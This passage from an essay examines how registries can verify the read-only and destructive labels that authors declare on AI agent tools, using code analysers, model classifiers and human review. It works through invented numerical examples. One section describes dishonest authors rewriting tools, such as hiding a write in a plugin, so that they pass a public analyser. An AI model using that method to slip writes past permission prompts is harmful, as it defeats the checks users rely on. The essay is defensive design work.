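A declared label gives the checker a specific claim to disprove. The checker can refute `readOnlyHint: true` on `find_invoice` and stop as soon as one run leaves a new row behind. Labels also help an auditor choose which tools to check. If an author has left `readOnlyHint` at its cautious default, the host should prompt anyway, so the auditor can skip that tool and focus on those labeled safe.

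*CIll* (2026) uses a similar shortcut in program verification. A language model proposes statements that would help prove a property of a program. Proving each statement can take a lot of computation, so the system first looks for a violation within a limited number of steps and gives the model the shortest one it finds. A false statement can pass this search, just as a false label can pass a few trial calls.

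Supplied claims can also make full proofs easier. If a programmer writes that a function takes a number and returns text, a type checker only has to check that the code does this. Type inference has to work out the types itself, which is impossible in general for some type systems. Joe Wells proved in the 1990s that no program can always recover the types a programmer leaves out of System F, a small formal language with generic functions, although checking fully annotated System F code is simple.

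Houdini, an assistant for Java programmers, guesses annotations so that a person doesn't have to declare them. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024), it suggests annotations using rules of thumb, and the program checker ESC/Java verifies or refutes them. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) explains the procedure. Houdini assumes that a large set of guesses are all true and tries to prove each one on that assumption. It removes the guesses it can't prove and repeats the process until it can prove all that remain.

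The same procedure would work for effect labels. Suppose the accounting server has three functions, and the registry guesses that all of them only read:

| Function | What it does | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_customers` | Runs a fixed `SELECT` | Passes | Passes |
| `save_search` | Runs an `INSERT` | Fails | Already removed |
| `find_invoice` | Runs a `SELECT`, then calls `save_search` | Passes, because the checker still assumes that `save_search` only reads | Fails |

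In round 3 only `list_customers` is left. It passes again, and the procedure stops.

If the checker is sound, it removes wrong guesses, so the guesses can come from any source. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) gets its guesses from a language model and filters them with Houdini, which needs at most one call to the checker per guess. *Quokka* (2025) also uses a model's guesses. Its verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the method requires only that the "true" and "false" results be correct.

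Houdini also removes true guesses that it can't prove. If `list_customers` called a procedure stored in the database, the checker might not be able to analyze the procedure and would then drop the read-only claim, even if the procedure only reads. A tool that loses its label this way is unresolved, and the registry shouldn't treat its author as having made a false claim.

I think the argument that a checker needs the author's label is weaker for MCP because it has only four hints. Guessing matters in program proofs because a programmer could write endlessly many statements about a loop. With four hints, a registry can guess the safe value of each one for every tool and let the checker remove the guesses it can't confirm. The author's label saves some computation but doesn't help with the proof.

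More detailed declarations would help more. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated world in which each tool has a "footprint", a pattern listing what it reads and writes. The footprint of `update_event` covers only the event whose number the caller supplies. A program can use footprints to prove that one call doesn't affect another, which would be hard to do with four true-or-false values. Kovalenko and Redchych say such declarations take little work, at one effect, one flag and one pattern per tool, but they designed the tools themselves. Describing somebody else's library would be harder.

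### Facts that the code doesn't contain

When a tool deletes a file from a cloud storage service, its code shows the delete request but not whether the service keeps deleted files for, say, thirty days. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for software that runs agent skills, therefore treats deletion from any remote store that the software doesn't control as irreversible, like sending an email. A tool author who knows the service could correct this label.

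Tool authors know only part of what determines the correct label, though. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rate tool calls on a five-level scale from R0, the harmless end, to R4, which includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders. They count a change as fully recoverable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A tool author may know that a service keeps old versions, but permission to restore them depends on the user's account.

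Claims that an effect is reversible are the hardest for an auditor to check. If a registry accepts them without testing, a dishonest author can claim that every deletion is reversible. The registry could instead require the author to name the recovery step, then test it by deleting something in a test account, carrying out the step and comparing the result with the original.

Waghmare and Sufi ran tests like this on real tools. They had rated `git_commit` as recoverable in their registry because a user can undo a commit with a soft reset, but the reset didn't fully restore the repository if a merge was pending. Restoring a saved copy of a file can also erase changes that a colleague made after the agent's edit. A recovery claim may therefore need conditions, which `destructiveHint` can't express.

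### The case for ignoring the author

An audit needs a declared label to test, and more than half of the tools in Afsar's random sample had none. A label supplied by a template gives little information about the tool. For example, Zitnik Lab's framework marks tools as read-only unless a developer changes the label or one of its few built-in exceptions applies.

Replacing declared labels with inferred ones also lets the registry apply one standard. Vendors disagree about whether overwriting a record is destructive, so their labels can mean different things even when the vendors are honest. A classifier can follow a single rule, such as Kovalenko and Redchych's, which labels an action by its consequence rather than its mechanism. Under that rule, sending an email is destructive because the sender can't undo it once the recipients have read it.

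StackOne uses one rule across its catalogue of connectors to derive the hints from each action's declared effect. But it never infers `idempotentHint`, because it considers the type of web request a poor guide, and it sets `openWorldHint` to true on every tool. It gives no accuracy figures.

A language model may apply a standard less consistently than a fixed rule would. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model classify 20 tools ten times each. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got action labels that varied between runs. A registry can keep a label stable by storing the first answer, but that answer may be wrong.

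A registry that writes its own labels can also give different labels to different calls to the same tool. The classifier that Waghmare and Sufi built looks at a call's arguments and has 58 rules that give a lower rating to specific harmless forms of a call. They recommend that such a rule recognise a narrow safe form, because the absence of an alarming word is weak evidence that a call is safe. Their program gave the expected rating in all 738 rule checks, but the expected ratings came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows its rules.

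A checker that sees the author's claim may be biased towards accepting it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reviews evidence that language models go along with a user's stated beliefs, and that they rated identical academic papers higher when these were attributed to elite institutions. It also suggests that a model might overlook a vulnerability in code from a long-time contributor.

For agent tools, the closest evidence is the experiment by Shi and colleagues. When asked whether a description fitted the code, a model missed more than half of the mismatches it found when asked to look for mismatches. The model saw the description both times, so the experiment doesn't show how much hiding the description would help.

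### How accurate automatic labels are

Several research teams have had language models label tools and then compared the labels with people's judgement:

- Yan built a program that sits between the agent and the server and sorts tools by kind of action, such as reading, sending, deleting or spending.
- *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) labelled 3,264 tools as read, write or administer.
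- *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) assigned five security attributes to each tool.
- *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) predicted which outside data sources a tool draws on, which is close to what `openWorldHint` is about.

| Labels | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | Consensus of three people, on 100 tools | 90% on the main action, 69% on the full set |
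| Read, write or administer | One independent rater, on 150 tools | 82%, kappa 0.70 |
| Five security attributes | Human annotators, on 80 tools | Kappa 0.95 |
| Outside data sources | Evaluators who read the source code | 93.7% of tools |

Agreement on whether a tool is read-only was higher than the overall 82%. Of the 27 disagreements, 20 were about whether a tool writes or administers, so at most 7 of the 150 tools could have involved a disagreement about whether the tool only reads.

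The bigger problem is that all four systems relied on descriptions and other metadata, not code. A language model that reads a description mostly restates the author's claim in a standard vocabulary. If the description of `find_invoice` leaves out the saved search, the inferred label will too, and three careful people reading the same text will agree with the label. Yan didn't test misleading descriptions and warns that the classifier isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, the evaluators' agreement with the inferred risk labels fell after they read the code.

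There is less evidence about programs that do read code. The rule-based program that Yao and colleagues tested missed most destructive tools. Their language models erred only towards caution when checked against people's judgments. But only 12 of the 60 tools in that check were harmless according to the models' labels, so it gives little evidence of how many destructive tools the models miss.

Yao and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They edited the confirmation code or annotations of 20 tools, left 4 unchanged and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models identified the confirmation step correctly every time. A registry could likewise test its own analyser by adding writes to read-only tools, but this would probably overstate the analyser's accuracy, since DCIChecker's direct prompt found artificial mismatches much more easily than real ones.

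### A thousand tools

Suppose a registry has 1,000 tools, of which 400 write and 600 only read. Authors mistakenly label 20 of the writing tools as read-only and leave 30% of the harmless ones unmarked. The analyser misses 15% of the writing tools and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A host can skip the prompt under one of three rules:

| The host skips the prompt if | Writing tools that run without a prompt | Harmless tools that prompt |
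|---|---|---|
| The analyser finds the tool read-only | 60 | 30 |
| The author labels it read-only | 20 | 180 |
| Both do | 3, if the errors are independent | 201 |

The 3 is 15% of the 20 mislabelled tools. The 201 is 180 + 30 − 9, where the 9 are the tools that the author left unmarked and the analyser also flagged.

These numbers are invented, but some have real counterparts. When Yan simulated rules that block a whole category of action, the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools in the category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Asking the user about low-confidence cases changed these rates to 11% and 7%.

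Tool authors' error rate, 20 of 400 writing tools, is close to the share of destructive tools labeled safe in Yao and colleagues' sample, though that share may be an underestimate. The 30% rate of missing labels is probably too low. At the rate Afsar found, about 350 of the 600 harmless tools would trigger a prompt.

In this example, labels alone let fewer writing tools through than inference alone, because honest authors make fewer mistakes about their own tools than the analyser does. Auditing is safer still, and it requires the analyser to examine only the 440 tools labelled read-only (420 harmless and 20 writing) instead of all 1,000. However, auditing causes 201 unnecessary prompts, compared with 30 for inference alone.

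The independence assumption is doubtful, because an author may not know that a library writes to disk, and DCIChecker doesn't look inside libraries either. Libraries also caused most of the false privacy labels that Arkalakis's team found on Android. Suppose half of the 20 wrong labels come from writes inside libraries, and the analyser misses all 10 of those and about 15% of the other 10. Then 11 or 12 tools that write get through. If the analyser misses every write that the author mislabelled, all 20 get through, and the audit adds prompts without catching any wrong labels.

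### When the author is dishonest

The advantage of auditing comes from the author's honesty. Let m be the chance that an author labels a writing tool read-only, and a the chance that the analyser misses it. If the errors are independent, the share of writing tools that get past both is:

m × a

With careless authors, m is 0.05 and the share is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%. A dishonest author labels every writing tool read-only, so m is 1 and the share is 15%, the same share the analyser would miss without any label.

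An audit can miss more mislabelled tools when some authors are dishonest, because they can run a public analyser before submitting and rewrite a tool until it passes, for example by moving the write into a plugin. Suppose such authors own 20 of the 400 tools that write, and honest authors mislabel 5% of the other 380. The audit passes about 3 of the 19 honest mistakes and all 20 dishonest tools, or 23 mislabelled tools in total.

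With an over-approximating analysis, a is zero as long as the analysis's assumptions hold, so the dishonest author gets a prompt. The label then adds no safety, and the registry uses it only to decide which tools to analyse. But the analysis would probably flag far more than 5% of the harmless tools, because it can't clear any tool containing a call it can't follow.

### Hiding the label from the analyser

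A registry can use the label to choose which tools to examine without showing the label to the model that examines them. The model lists the tool's effects from the code, and an ordinary program compares the list with the label. The registry has to remove the label from the code first, since in Python it often sits on the line above the function, and should also remove comments that make the same claim.

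After the model answers, the registry can reveal the label and ask for a counterexample. If the registry keeps the first answer on record, this question can only add effects to the list.

Yao and colleagues worked partly this way. Their two models labelled each tool without seeing each other's answers or those of the earlier program, and a third model settled disagreements by reading the code again. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, the model and the human annotators also worked independently. Neither study measured the effect of this independence. A registry could measure it by giving an analyser the same tools with a true label, a false label and no label, then comparing the errors.

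### Letting authors confirm a draft

When authors leave tools unlabeled, the registry can also use inference to draft a label for the author to confirm or correct. Drafting is cheap. Bühler and colleagues spent $99.25 generating two sets of permission manifests for 296 servers, or about 17 cents per manifest. Writing manifests by hand took them about 20 minutes per server.

In the example, suppose authors leave 120 of the writing tools unmarked, as well as the 180 harmless ones. The analyser would draft a read-only label for 171 of the harmless tools and, by mistake, for 18 of the writing ones. If authors accept every draft without checking them, 30 harmless tools still prompt, the same as with inference alone. Another 21 writing tools run without a prompt, made up of those 18 and the 3 that got past the audit. This is about as safe as using labels alone, with a sixth as many unnecessary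 prompts. If authors caught two-thirds of the wrong drafts, the 21 would fall to 9.

Some evidence suggests that tool authors wouldn't catch many mistakes in permissions drafted for them. When Bühler and colleagues sent their drafts to developers, one pointed out that a server didn't need to read files, and another wanted to limit access to environment variables to the ones the server used. Nobody named a missing permission, although that was the most common mistake in the drafts the researchers checked by hand.

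Most developers never replied, so the omissions may have been mainly on servers whose developers did not respond. But a missing item in a list is harder to notice than a wrong one, and a draft that wrongly labels a tool read-only is wrong because it leaves out an effect. Unanswered drafts also limit the benefit, because those tools keep prompting. A registry that asks developers at submission would get more answers than researchers who post on a project's GitHub page.

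People who approve draft ratings in bulk may also let errors through. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, one of the two reviewed 150 ratings and settled most of them by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. The system had proposed R0 for `browser_find`, even though the tool has an option to save its output to a file.

Asking authors about facts would probably work better than asking them to approve a draft label. For example, the registry could ask a question that only the author can answer: "This tool adds a row to `recent_searches`. Who can see that table?" It could also ask authors for their own label before showing them the draft.

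If an analyser drafts a label and the tool's author confirms it, the label is not independent of that analyser. If the registry audits the label with the same analyser, the two will agree whether or not the label is true, so the audit should use a different analyser or trial calls.

### Sending only the disagreements to a person

People can also settle the cases where the label and the analyser disagree. Of the 440 tools labelled read-only in the example, the analyser flags 38, of which 17 write and 21 are harmless. A careful reviewer of those 38 would correct the 17 false labels and clear the 21 false alarms. That leaves 3 writing tools without a prompt and 180 harmless tools with one.

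A real comparison produced a review queue of similar size. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own AI-assisted ratings of 481 tools with the tool authors' hints. For 20 tools (4%), the hints would have let a call run where the ratings required approval. For 41 others, the hints would have required approval where the ratings did not. Those mismatches only cause extra prompts, so a reviewer could leave them until later. Neither the hints nor the ratings are known to be correct.

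Which disagreements go to a reviewer also matters. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has three language models rate each tool's risk from 1 to 5, and a person reviews the tool only if the ratings differ by at least two levels. Level 1 is for tools that only read and level 2 includes minor reversible actions, so the models can disagree about whether a tool changes anything without triggering a review. For effect labels, a registry would have to send a reviewer any disagreement over a safe value, such as read-only.

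This method can't find the tools that both the author and the analyser wrongly consider safe. To catch some of them, the reviewer can also examine a random sample of the tools on which the two agree. In the example, the analyser accepts the read-only labels of about 400 tools. If 3 of those tools write, a sample of 50 has about a one in three chance of including at least one. If 20 do, the chance is over 90%, and the sample would contain two or three on average. The sample gives the registry a rough idea of whether the author and the analyser are making the same mistakes.
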